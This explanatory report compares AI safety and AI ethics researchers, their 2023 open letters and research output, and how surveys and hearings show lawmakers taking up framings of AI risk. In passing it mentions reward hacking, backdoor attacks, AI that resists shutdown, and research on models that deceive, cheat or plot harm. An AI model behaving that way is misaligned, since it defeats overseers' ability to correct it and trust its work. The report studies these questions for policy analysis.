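# Lawmakers' views of AI risk and the experts they hear: AI safety and AI ethics researchers compared

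## Two research communities and the path to a legislature's agenda

Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics both study how artificial intelligence (AI) can do harm and how to prevent it. Safety researchers work mainly on preventing severe accidents, misuse or loss of control involving advanced AI, while ethics researchers work mainly on harms from AI systems in use, including problems with fairness, accountability, privacy and labour. Members of both fields advise legislators, and since 2023 they have often disagreed in public about which problems should take priority.

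The two communities disagree most sharply about existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. "Extinction risk" covers only the dying out. Much of the argument is about framing, which is presenting an issue in a way that selects which problem matters, who causes it and what should be done. A senator who hears that AI might cause human extinction and a senator who hears that it wrongly turns down loan applicants may both decide to regulate, but they will probably write different bills. Either problem first has to reach the policy agenda, the set of problems getting serious attention from lawmakers and officials at a given time.

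### Where the two fields came from

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI safety research to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Both worried about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every cognitive task. Bostrom argued that its outcome could be so extremely good or bad that researchers must work out how to control it before it is built. Yudkowsky believes that any superintelligence built with current methods would escape control and kill everyone.

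In 2016 a group of machine-learning researchers turned these worries into laboratory problems in a paper called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They listed five:

- harmful side effects of pursuing a goal;
- reward hacking, where a system scores well on its measured objective without doing the intended task;
- scalable oversight, or how people can supervise work that they cannot cheaply check;
- safe exploration, or how a system can learn by trial and error without a disastrous error;
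- distributional shift, where conditions in use differ from those in training.

Effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with the resources available, brought people into AI safety research and gave many of them a moral reason to put the far future first.

AI ethics research grew out of the older fields of critical theory, applied ethics, and science and technology studies. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), it gained momentum when deployed systems began to cause visible, documented harms. A well-known early example is Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's 2018 study, which measured unequal accuracy in commercial software that classifies faces by gender. Typical questions are whether an algorithm that denies someone medical care is biased, whether the patient can appeal, and who is accountable for the mistake. Safety researchers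 tend to attribute a problem to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to ask who chose the objective and whose interests it serves.

AI safety and AI ethics researchers organised at almost the same time. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) dates a group on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning to December 2014, and a conference in Puerto Rico on safe and beneficial AI to January 2015. More than 8,000 people signed the conference's open letter. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, a safety group, and the Algorithmic Justice League, an ethics group, were both founded in 2016.

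AI ethics and AI safety researchers publish in different places. Ethics research has two main conferences, the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), both founded in 2018. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference devoted solely to it, according to *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026). Much new safety work appears first as preprints and blog posts, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had to collect many papers by hand from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. The two fields also use different vocabularies. In their collection, only ethics papers dealt with racial disparity, facial recognition or the lack of recourse against automated decisions, and only safety papers dealt with catastrophic risks or backdoor attacks, in which someone plants a hidden trigger in a model.

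The two fields' funding is harder to compare. The Musk Foundation was the largest listed donor in 2021 to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, giving about €3.5 million according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Donors close to effective altruism have also paid the salaries of experts who work in legislators' offices as fellows. Industry has employed people in both fields. Margaret Mitchell oversaw ethical AI research at Google, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who has written on both safety and ethics, lists Google DeepMind among her affiliations. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suspect that funding may be a main cause of the hostility between the fields, but they did not study it.

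### The open letters of 2023

The quarrel became public in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not do so quickly. The institute's page is dated 22 March, although critics gave 28 March as the publication date. More than 2,000 people had signed by the end of the month, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the count later passed 31,000.

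The pause got most of the headlines, but the letter's signatories also called for new regulatory authorities for AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks to distinguish real from synthetic material, independent audits, liability for harm caused by AI, and public funding for technical safety research.

The first footnote of the institute's letter cited a 2021 FAccT paper, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", as evidence that AI poses profound risks. The paper had warned about ever larger language models, but its authors, among them Mitchell, Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, did not welcome the citation. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell complained that the letter took questionable ideas for granted and set priorities that suited the institute's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now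 is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said.

The four authors published a joint reply on 31 March through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023). They called the danger from "powerful digital minds" imaginary and the focus on it a product of longtermism, a philosophy that gives great moral weight to people in the far future. They argued that talk of such minds exaggerates what the software can do and shifts responsibility from the companies to the product. This is an early form of the distraction claim, that attention to existential risk reduces attention to the present harms of AI. They named three harms that they thought the Future of Life Institute had ignored: the exploitation of workers and mass taking of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

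Their charge that the letter "addresses none of the ongoing harms" goes too far. Its signatories asked whether machines should flood information channels with propaganda, proposed watermarks, and objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". The four authors endorsed the watermarks and the point about tech leaders. But they were right that the letter doesn't mention exploited workers or taken data. Their own demands began with transparency. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and model architectures, always make clear when people are looking at synthetic media, and answer for what their products put out. They also wanted a say for the people most affected, such as migrants facing automated border controls, gig workers, and artists whose work companies had used.

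The two groups' texts from that spring were closer on remedies than on what the problem was. Both groups wanted regulation, disclosure of synthetic media and some way to hold developers responsible. The safety researchers also wanted a pause and tracking of computing power, while the ethics researchers wanted protection for workers and disclosure of training data.

On 30 May a different non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, took the opposite approach and published a single sentence with no policy proposals. Its *Statement on AI Risk* begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and then places that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. The centre explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short statement would let them see how many others shared the concern. The New York Times journalist Kevin Roose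 (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed, including top executives of three leading AI companies. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, its director, Dan Hendrycks, listed misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks and asked governments to confront the threat to human existence as well.

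The ethics field answered with its own collective statement in June, during FAccT's annual meeting in Chicago. Members of FAccT welcomed the growing calls for AI that protects the public interest and fundamental rights. They said their research had long anticipated harms from systems "of all levels of complexity and capability", from biased algorithms that deny people lifesaving care to language models that worsen manipulation. They argued that the tools to design, audit or resist such systems already exist and that policymakers should use them. More than 150 people signed at first, according to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*, and the list later grew past 250. Two of the signatories, Alondra Nelson and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, had advised the Biden White House on AI. The statement was much milder in tone than the March reply and did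 not use the word "longtermism".

Some of the same organisations soon tried to combine the two agendas. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth organisation, asked for three American policies meant to address both present harms and emerging threats. The institute nevertheless made its larger demand stricter, and in 2025 it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

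### Why "AI experts versus ethics researchers" is a poor label

Both safety and ethics researchers have been called "AI experts". In 2023, Reuters used the term for critics of the pause letter, and two months later the Center for AI Safety used it for people who feared extinction from AI. Gebru, an ethics researcher, is a computer scientist, while Bostrom, whose book on superintelligence shaped the safety field, is a philosopher. Some press accounts nonetheless describe the dispute as one between AI experts and ethicists, which favors one side on technical questions before either has made an argument.

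Some people also work on both sides of the line. Seth Lazar, a philosopher, sat on the FAccT executive committee that signed the June statement, and Nelson signed it too; the same year the two of them published on AI safety, and Bo and colleagues count them among the scholars trying to close the gap. Nelson also appears among the contributors to the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chaired. (Roytburg and Miller complain that the report largely neglects bias and fairness, so a mixed list of authors does not guarantee a mixed product.)

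In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) go further in challenging the two-camp picture. They treat "Ethics" and "Alignment", their name for the safety side, as stereotypes used in public debate that describe few real people well. Security professionals, open-source developers, investors, large technology companies and people who want AI to advance faster fit neither. People's opinions also vary independently on many questions, such as whether intelligence can be measured as a quantity, whether recent systems are a real step change, and whether openly released models are dangerous. A person may think both that AI is advancing very fast and that concentrated corporate power is the main thing to fear.

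AI safety and AI ethics researchers still differ in their factual beliefs and moral priorities. Their main factual disagreement is about the probability of AI agents that nobody can control. Safety researchers generally expect such agents to become possible if the technology keeps developing, while ethics researchers generally consider them a negligible prospect for the foreseeable future. Even if they agreed on the odds, they would still differ morally. Safety researchers mostly focus on the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to those who already carry the heaviest burdens.

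Each side has a serious complaint about the other's reasoning. Ethics researchers object that safety researchers assign probabilities to catastrophe without evidence and seldom explain how it would happen. Safety researchers reply that nobody yet knows how to ensure that a powerful system's goals are compatible with human ones, and that calling this worry a fetish or a religion is not an argument against it. The dispute is heated enough that Bristow and colleagues withheld some of their references to protect the individuals concerned.

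### How far apart the communities are

Two studies have tried to measure the distance between AI safety and AI ethics researchers by counting papers. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the set. By their measure, 83.1% of co-authorship ties joined people in the same group. A chain of five co-authorships could connect 16.9% of the pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when they assigned the labels at random.

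That is decent evidence of separation, but 51.0% of those 4,564 authors were "mixed", with keywords from both fields in their work, which is hard to reconcile with a complete split. Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between the fields depends on a few brokers, because the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the fields. But the figure was still 86.4% when the labels were shuffled, so nearly all of that concentration comes from the general shape of the network and is little evidence about safety and ethics in particular.

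Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh asked instead whether papers take up the other field's ideas. They had a language model read 3,555 papers, about half from each field, and score each from 1 to 4 on how directly it engages with the other field and how far it combines the concerns of both. On these scores 95.4% of papers counted as disengaged. Only 163 did not:

| How the paper treats the other field | Papers |
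|---|---|
| Places both sets of concerns side by side without debating them | 72 |
| Engages with the other field and builds on shared problems | 59 |
| Rejects the other field's framing outright | 32 |

Most of the 95.4% probably reflects ordinary specialisation. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the disagreement, but their scores cannot show whether a refusal took place. A paper gets the same label whether its author holds the other field in contempt, cites it only in passing, or is writing a technical study of the inner circuits of a language model. The scoring was also not very reliable. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between the researchers' scores and the model's was only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combination. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and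 revised some of their judgments, so the higher figures are not an independent check.

Sorting papers by conference also makes the two communities harder to tell apart. Everything in the AIES proceedings counted as ethics, but Belfield published his study of AI activism there while working at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

Open rejection of the other field is rare in print, and it comes mostly from the ethics side, which produced 26 of the 32 confrontational papers. Safety papers mention ethics more often than ethics papers mention safety, though usually in passing. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not cover social media or the internet forums where safety researchers argue, so relations between the fields may well be more hostile than they appear in print. They also found that both fields study how to make models explainable, whether benchmarks measure what they are meant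 to, and what to do about weak governance. Papers that seriously engage with the other side often concern whose values an AI system should follow. None of the 59 bridging papers dealt with making systems robust against attack.

Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers, interviewed 17, and grouped them by method. They found a divide that differs from the usual one between safety and ethics. Technical researchers tended to place less value on studies with human participants and to collaborate less across disciplines. Most respondents came through a conference that aims to bring safety and ethics together, so they are probably friendlier to the other side than their colleagues are. For a legislator choosing witnesses, a researcher's method may matter as much as whether they work on safety or ethics. An engineer and a sociologist who both work on present harms can give very different testimony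 about what counts as evidence.

### How a problem reaches the agenda

Political scientists have studied for decades why governments take up some problems and not others. Three of their ideas are useful here, although none was originally about AI.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argue in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) that a legislature can deal with only a few matters at a time. In their account, most policy therefore stays the same for years under the care of specialists, then changes abruptly when an issue, often newly described, attracts wider notice. A committee that spends its only AI hearing of the spring on loss of control, for example, cannot use it to examine hiring software. If attention is that scarce, the institution makes AI safety and AI ethics researchers compete for it, however well they get along. But the theory does not settle whether AI's share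 of attention is fixed, and an alarming letter might increase it for both fields.

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on interviews about American health and transport policy, describes three largely independent streams: problems that people notice, solutions that specialists have ready, and political circumstances such as elections or the public mood. Policy changes when the three meet, usually for a short time. Policy entrepreneurs, the people or groups who invest effort in getting lawmakers to adopt a problem or a solution, try to join the streams before the opportunity passes. The Future of Life Institute did this when it published detailed policy recommendations on 12 April 2023, about two weeks after its letter had made the news. In Kingdon's account, a one-sentence warning can draw attention to a problem, but someone still has to supply a draft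 policy.

Writing about international cooperation in 1992, Peter Haas argued that when officials do not understand a technical problem, they turn to what he called an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share values, standards of evidence, a policy aim and beliefs about what causes the problem. Nuclear scientists and strategists played this role before the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Belfield applied the idea to AI and credited AI researchers with helping to put autonomous weapons on the United Nations' agenda, though they did not win a ban.

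Belfield also used a list of conditions under which such communities persuade governments: the issue is uncertain and prominent, and the experts have access to decision-makers, reach them early, and are more united than their rivals. In 2020 he judged that the "AI community", which for him included both safety and ethics groups, met these conditions fairly well, but that it was unclear whether it would stay united. It is doubtful that this was ever one community by Haas's definition, because the two fields disagree about both causes and values. The 2023 letters made that disagreement visible to lawmakers, who could from then on find a qualified expert for either framing.

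## What surveys of lawmakers show

It is unclear which framing lawmakers believe, because few researchers have asked them. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) knew of only one earlier survey of American policymakers about AI. In that survey, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 690 local officials about adopting technologies such as self-driving cars and autonomous surgery. Hatz and colleagues asked about a much wider range of effects and policies, but their respondents were also local officials, and none sat in Congress or a state legislature.

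### American local officials in 2022 and 2023

Hatz and colleagues put the same questions to two separate random samples of elected officials from counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. CivicPulse, a non-profit that surveys officials for researchers, collected 524 complete responses in May and June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and 504 in May and June 2023. Across both surveys, 57% of respondents counted as Republicans and 36% as Democrats. The places they served were somewhat larger, better educated and more Democratic than typical.

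Most questions were about the years 2025 to 2050. With the two waves combined, 83% of officials expected AI to increase surveillance in their community, and 69% expected more misinformation in the news and on social media. Majorities also expected worse data security (64%), more political polarisation (59%) and a weaker American democracy (53%). On local jobs, 48% expected a decrease and 17% an increase. However, 62% expected AI to speed up innovation, and 51% expected improvements in transport and infrastructure.

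Officials rated whether surveillance would rise or fall, not whether a rise would be bad, so some of the 83% who expected a rise may want one. They were also unsure about bias and discrimination, a central concern of AI ethics research. On this question, 21% answered "don't know" and 28% chose the neutral answer, so about half did not predict a change in either direction.

Opinion on regulation moved a great deal between the waves, and so did the outlook for the rest of the century:

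| Share of local officials | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Agree that government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats who agree | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans who agree | 43% | 68% |
| Expect AI's overall effect to 2100 to be positive | 37% | 22% |
| Expect AI's overall effect to 2100 to be negative | 35% | 55% |

The gap between the parties on regulation halved, from 32 percentage points to 16, but the narrowing may be chance, since Hatz and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the parties' shifts. Their tables include no significance test for the change in the outlook to 2100, but a fall of 15 points between two samples of about 500 is more than sampling error would normally produce.

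Officials may well have become gloomier about the nearer future too after ChatGPT's release, although Hatz and colleagues concluded that expectations for 2025 to 2050 had not shifted. Their main analysis counted every "don't know" as a neutral answer. In an appendix, they instead used officials' other responses to estimate what the undecided would have said. In that analysis, five of the 17 expectations became significantly worse between the waves: those for jobs, quality of life, the economy, democracy and misinformation.

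The two survey waves cannot show what changed officials' minds. ChatGPT's release, the pause letter and a great deal of press coverage came between them, and the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction while CivicPulse was collecting the second set of answers. CivicPulse also surveyed different people each year, so Hatz and colleagues could not track how any one official's views changed. They also did not ask whose advice the officials had heard.

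Many of these officials had little reason to think hard about AI. Most (57%) thought it unlikely that their local government would have to make decisions about it in the next few years. Only 30% felt adequately informed to make such decisions, while 52% did not, according to the paper's summary (the results section gives 54%). Their survey answers are probably closer to first impressions than to settled positions.

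### No question about extinction

Hatz and colleagues' list of 17 effects did not include human extinction or loss of control over AI. The closest was war between great powers, which 56% of respondents expected AI to make more likely; 24% said they didn't know. The question about 2100 covered a long enough period for existential risk to matter, but respondents rated only how positive or negative AI's overall effect on the United States would be. An official who answered "very negative" could have been thinking of mass unemployment, a surveillance state or the end of humanity. Respondents also explained their answers in their own words, but the paper reports only the ratings.

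The list of 15 policies similarly left out a pause in AI development and the tracking of computing power, two measures that set safety researchers apart in 2023. The closest item was regulation to ensure that AI systems are "safe, robust, and fair", which 72% of officials supported. That wording combines the aims of both fields, so the result does not show which field's aims officials had in mind. Officials also favoured stricter data privacy rules (80%), retraining for people at risk of losing work to automation (76%) and stricter requirements for AI in judicial decisions (55%), but 58% opposed a universal basic income.

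Each official saw only five of the 15 policies, to keep the questionnaire short. Each percentage therefore comes from about 340 answers and has a margin of error of about five points. Although 52% of those asked backed bias audits of hiring software, a majority of all officials may not.

Hostility to AI safety research probably doesn't explain why the survey left out extinction. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker in the effective altruism movement, paid for the data collection, and three of the four authors list an affiliation with the Centre for the Governance of AI. Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that theSURVEY items reflect their own priorities and may miss some of policymakers' concerns.

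Giving officials a list of options also suggests answers to them. An official who has never connected AI with surveillance can readily agree that AI will increase surveillance once a form mentions it, while one who is very worried about extinction has no box to tick. But adding extinction to the list would lead some people to express a concern they had never had before. A better test would first ask officials what worries them about AI, without examples, and only then offer a list.

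### British members of Parliament in 2023

The polling company YouGov surveyed 108 members of the House of Commons online between 3 and 31 May 2023 for Appraise, a network for people who work in AI policy and advocacy. According to Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), 44% of MPs felt optimistic about AI, and only 23% felt that they understood its implications for citizens and society. Carter's *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do — And Not Do?* adds that 27% were more pessimistic than optimistic and 29% were unsure.

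Most of the MPs had doubts about fairness and oversight. Only 9% thought AI's impact would be fairly distributed across society, while 63% thought it would not. Two-thirds were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content, and 46% were uncomfortable with AI deciding credit scores and insurance premiums. Information Age's *Just 6% of MPs confident in UK regulators to monitor AI* reports that 69% had no confidence in existing regulators to govern the technology.

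These are mostly the concerns of AI ethics researchers, but they are also the topics YouGov asked about. Appraise lists those topics as jobs, fairness, the speed of developments, regulators' competence and particular uses of AI, but not extinction. The fieldwork ended one day after the Center for AI Safety released its statement, so few of the MPs could have been thinking of it when they answered.

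The sample was about a sixth of the Commons. If YouGov had drawn it at random, the 44% would have a margin of error of roughly nine points either way. A sample this small is almost useless for comparing parties. Information Age reports that 7% of Conservative MPs and 6% of Labour MPs had confidence in the regulators. YouGov's *MPs survey June 2023* (2023), a separate poll that began a few days later, had 34 Labour members among its 114 respondents. If the earlier poll had a similar number, 6% of them would be about two people.

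British MPs seem much more optimistic about AI than the American local officials surveyed the same spring, only 22% of whom expected its overall effect to be good. The difference in wording could account for the entire gap, because YouGov asked about the general mood toward AI, while Hatz and colleagues asked about its effect on a whole country until 2100.

### Congressional aides

Newer polling covers the roughly 12,000 staff of the US Congress, who do most of the daily work of legislation. It comes from Capitol Pulse, a survey by an organisation called CNCT. HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* reports that 86% of the aides who responded named government over private industry as their first choice to regulate AI, including 77% of those working for Republicans and 96% of those working for Democrats. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State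 Hybrid* (2026) gives a later result, that 57% of respondents preferred a "reasonable combination" of federal and state rules to a single federal mandate. HillFaith reported nearly identical support for the combination in both parties.

The 86% doesn't necessarily show stronger support for regulation than the 74% among local officials in 2023, because the questions were different. The aides apparently had to choose between government and private industry, since the shares for the two add up to 100% in each party. Local officials rated a statement and could stay neutral. The word "reasonable" in the other question also makes disagreement awkward.

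HillFaith gives no sample size. It reports 88% support among aides over 30 and 94% among younger aides, but only 86% overall, which is possible only if a fair number of respondents gave no age. Both questions were about who should regulate AI, so the answers don't show which dangers the aides had in mind.

### Estimates from public statements

In 2026, the journalist Anusha Mathur sorted 256 members of Congress by their public statements and the bills they had proposed, rather than by questionnaire, for NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*. Nearly 70% of the Republicans seemed generally positive towards AI, and nearly 60% of the Democrats seemed generally critical. She then emailed every member to check. Several Democrats' press staff objected to the word "critical", and she ended up with a dozen fewer Democrats in that group. Her categories therefore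 partly reflect how members want to appear.

The party split Mathur found looks sharper than the one among local officials, but the two findings may be compatible. Hatz and colleagues found that Democrats and Republicans expected similar effects from AI and differed mainly over what government should do about them. Mathur often counted support for regulation as a sign of a critical attitude, so her categories combine expectations about AI's effects with views on regulation.

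*What Washington Says About AGI* tries to measure concern about existential risk separately. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.) It used one language model to search for each member of Congress's public statements about AI and a second to score them on several scales, including concern that AI endangers humanity as a whole and not only the United States. The first model found no substantial quotations from 151 members. Roughly 20 members appeared to take AGI seriously, but of the 21 it lists, seven worried only or mainly about losing a race with China. A legislator can therefore expect extremely powerful AI without accepting the safety researchers' framing.

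The members who scored highest on existential risk were mostly Democrats, but the author says the plot looks mostly like noise. The author spot-checked the scores and found them reasonable, which is weak validation. Public statements also may not reflect what members believe, since a member may keep a fear private or voice one for effect.

None of the published poll results from either country separates existential risk from other AI risks, so they cannot show what share of legislators think AI could cause human extinction, or whether that share has grown.

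### How old the answers are

The polls of elected officials are now more than three years old, and the same questions might well get different answers today because the conversation has changed. In April 2026 a congressional subcommittee held a roundtable on AI that "took a turn toward the existential" (Rep. Min's office, *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, 2026). Members also raised chatbots' handling of government data and the use of people's likenesses in pornography. By September, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reported proposals from both parties amid growing concern that developers could lose control of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

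The consulting firm Penta Group asked 2,060 policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and federal agencies what informs their opinions (Hawkins, 2026, *AI use surges among policymakers*). Of these, 27% said AI informed their views on a given topic, up from 17% in 2025 and about the same share as for experts and web searches. The sample size shows that large surveys of federal officials are feasible. But the question covered topics in general, and the reported results do not link any source of information to a particular belief about AI's dangers.

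## How individual legislators came to speak of extinction

No poll shows how many legislators fear human extinction from AI, but a few have talked about AI often enough to leave a dated record of their views. The clearest is that of Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, who opened two hearings about ten weeks apart in 2023. At the first, he seems to have mistaken a warning about extinction for one about jobs. At the second, he brought up extinction himself and called for a new agency that would work on keeping AI under control, among other things.

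### Blumenthal and Hawley in 2023

Blumenthal chaired a Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. At their first hearing on AI, on 16 May 2023, they heard from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer; and Gary Marcus, a psychologist known for criticising current AI. According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Blumenthal began by playing a clone of his own voice reading a speech that ChatGPT had written. He was frightened that the software might as easily have had him endorse Ukraine's surrender. He then listed harms that he said had already happened, including disinformation, housing discrimination, harassment of women and fraud by impersonation. His "biggest nightmare" was the loss of huge numbers of jobs.

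Later in the hearing Blumenthal read Altman one of Altman's own statements, that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs. Altman didn't correct him. He talked about employment and advised the senators to think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature". Marcus objected that jobs were probably not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never said what was. Altman then said that his industry could "cause significant harm to the world", which is much vaguer than the statement Blumenthal had read out.

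Blumenthal had a witness's own statement of the extinction claim in front of him and took it to be about work. He had also entered a Future of Life Institute memorandum into the hearing record. Coming across the safety researchers' argument was evidently not enough to change how he talked.

The Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement two weeks later. In late July Blumenthal's subcommittee heard three more witnesses: Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic; Yoshua Bengio; and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. This time Blumenthal spoke of "potentially even human extinction" in remarks his office published as *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*.

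| Blumenthal's opening remarks | 16 May 2023 | Late July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Gravest dangers | Mass loss of jobs | Extinction, engineered pandemics, AI that resists shutdown, and still the loss of jobs |
| Main remedies | Testing, disclosure of known risks, access for researchers, liability | Licences, outside audits, and an agency that also funds research on countermeasures |
| Lesson of social media | Congress "failed to seize that moment" | Congress must not "delay and disregard the danger" |

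Blumenthal explained the change by saying that people in Connecticut and elsewhere kept telling him AI was scary, and that the image of a machine out of control held their attention. He said those fears were "reinforced in a way by the testimony I've read" and that many other experts had mentioned the same threat.

This is unusually direct evidence that expert testimony affected Blumenthal's language, but the testimony may have confirmed a change that had begun before he read it. He chaired the subcommittee that heard these witnesses, and Bengio had publicly signed the pause letter in March. A senator who was already becoming worried about loss of control would have had good reason to want this panel.

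In May, Hawley asked about more ordinary dangers than extinction. He did ask whether AI would prove to be like the printing press, which spread knowledge and power, or "more like the atom bomb", and said that nobody in the room knew. But he used the bomb to mean a breakthrough with terrible and lasting consequences, not extinction. He had read a paper on how language models can predict survey answers, and he asked whether campaigns or foreign governments could use such predictions to steer voters. He also asked what would happen when companies trained AI on the personal data they already hold. CBS News' *Father of ChatGPT* (2023) quotes a list of harms he gave later in the hearing, which began with lost jobs and lost privacy and went on to the manipulation of behaviour and opinion. His office put election integrity and company liability in the headline of *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary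 Subcommittee Hearing* (2023).

Hawley also attended the July hearing. By then he and Blumenthal had introduced a bill to deny AI companies the immunity of Section 230, which protects social media companies from lawsuits over what their users post. They later proposed licensing developers of advanced AI, but Congress never enacted the proposal.

### Romney, Lieu and Sherman

In September 2023, Jeff Alstott, an information scientist at the research organisation RAND, told a Senate subcommittee about existential risks from AI, especially those involving biology. Mitt Romney, then a Republican senator from Utah, called AI a very dangerous development and said that the testimony of Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

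The remark comes from *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, a Politico investigation of October 2023 into donors close to effective altruism. Politico presented it as proof that Alstott's message had "landed with its intended audience". The remark shows that Romney took the testimony seriously, but it is poor evidence that the testimony converted him, because "underscored" suggests that he was already frightened. Alstott also wasn't the only witness to raise long-term risks, since Dewey Murdick, who directed a technology research centre at Georgetown University, testified about them beside him.

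Romney's later proposals suggest that he mainly feared weapons. In April 2024, he and three other senators published a plan for federal oversight of the most capable models, aimed at biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear dangers. The term "existential risk" covers both AI helping someone build a pathogen and AI escaping human control, but a person can fear the first without believing the second will happen.

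Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, was concerned before Romney or Blumenthal. He signed the Center for AI Safety's statement in May 2023, so his worry about extinction was public three years before the incidents of 2026. In January 2023 he introduced a House resolution on AI that ChatGPT had written for him. This makes him the legislator most likely to have been alarmed by using a chatbot himself, but the resolution asked Congress to pay attention to AI in general rather than to extinction.

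Brad Sherman, another Californian Democrat, has built a bill around an idea Altman had warned the senators against, that AI could become a "creature" with its own objectives. *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act* deals with that possibility and leaves out AI as a tool in human hands. As evidence, Sherman's office cites published research on models capable of deception, cheating and plotting murder. His office also claims that "virtually no research" addresses how to keep AI from developing its own ambitions. That overlooks a field that has worked on the objectives of AI systems since at least 2016, though the field spends far less than companies spend on making AI more capable.

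### One bill, several framings

On 29 September 2025, Blumenthal and Hawley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which addresses concerns of both safety and ethics researchers. It would create a programme in the Department of Energy and require developers of advanced AI to submit information about their systems before deploying them. The bill defines an "adverse AI incident" as one that involves any of several dangers, listing loss of control first, followed by weaponisation by an adversary and threats to critical infrastructure. The list also includes a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets.

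Descriptions of the bill differed in which of these dangers they emphasised. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the safety organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded, called it "an exciting step toward preventing catastrophic and existential risks". *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office, instead promised to track concerns about national security, civil liberties and labour protections. Hawley had heard the same testimony as Blumenthal two years earlier, but he chose to explain the bill to voters in these terms.

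A month later both men were promoting the GUARD Act, which has no connection to extinction. It would ban AI companions for minors and make chatbots disclose that they are not human. Parents whose children had killed or harmed themselves after using chatbots attended the launch, according to Senator Hawley's office (*Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues*, 2025). Both senators had been campaigning on online child safety, or at least on the power of social media companies, since before ChatGPT existed, and they continued that work after they began to speak of extinction.

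### Sanders and the legislators who put work or discrimination first

Concern about jobs led Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, to the subject of superintelligence. In late 2025 The Independent quoted him asking whether billionaires such as Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos lay awake worrying about working people. "What are they gonna do when people have no jobs?" he said.

In February 2026 Senator Sanders visited California with Ro Khanna, the Democratic representative for Silicon Valley. *‘Slow this thing down’*, an article reposted by Sanders's office, reports that the two met "senior leaders" at the "most prominent tech companies" but would not name them. Outsiders therefore cannot judge what the executives contributed to Sanders's views. During the visit he repeated his earlier call for a halt to new AI data centres. On 25 February he told the Senate that AI and robotics had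 begun "the most profound technological revolution in world history" (Congressional Record, 2026).

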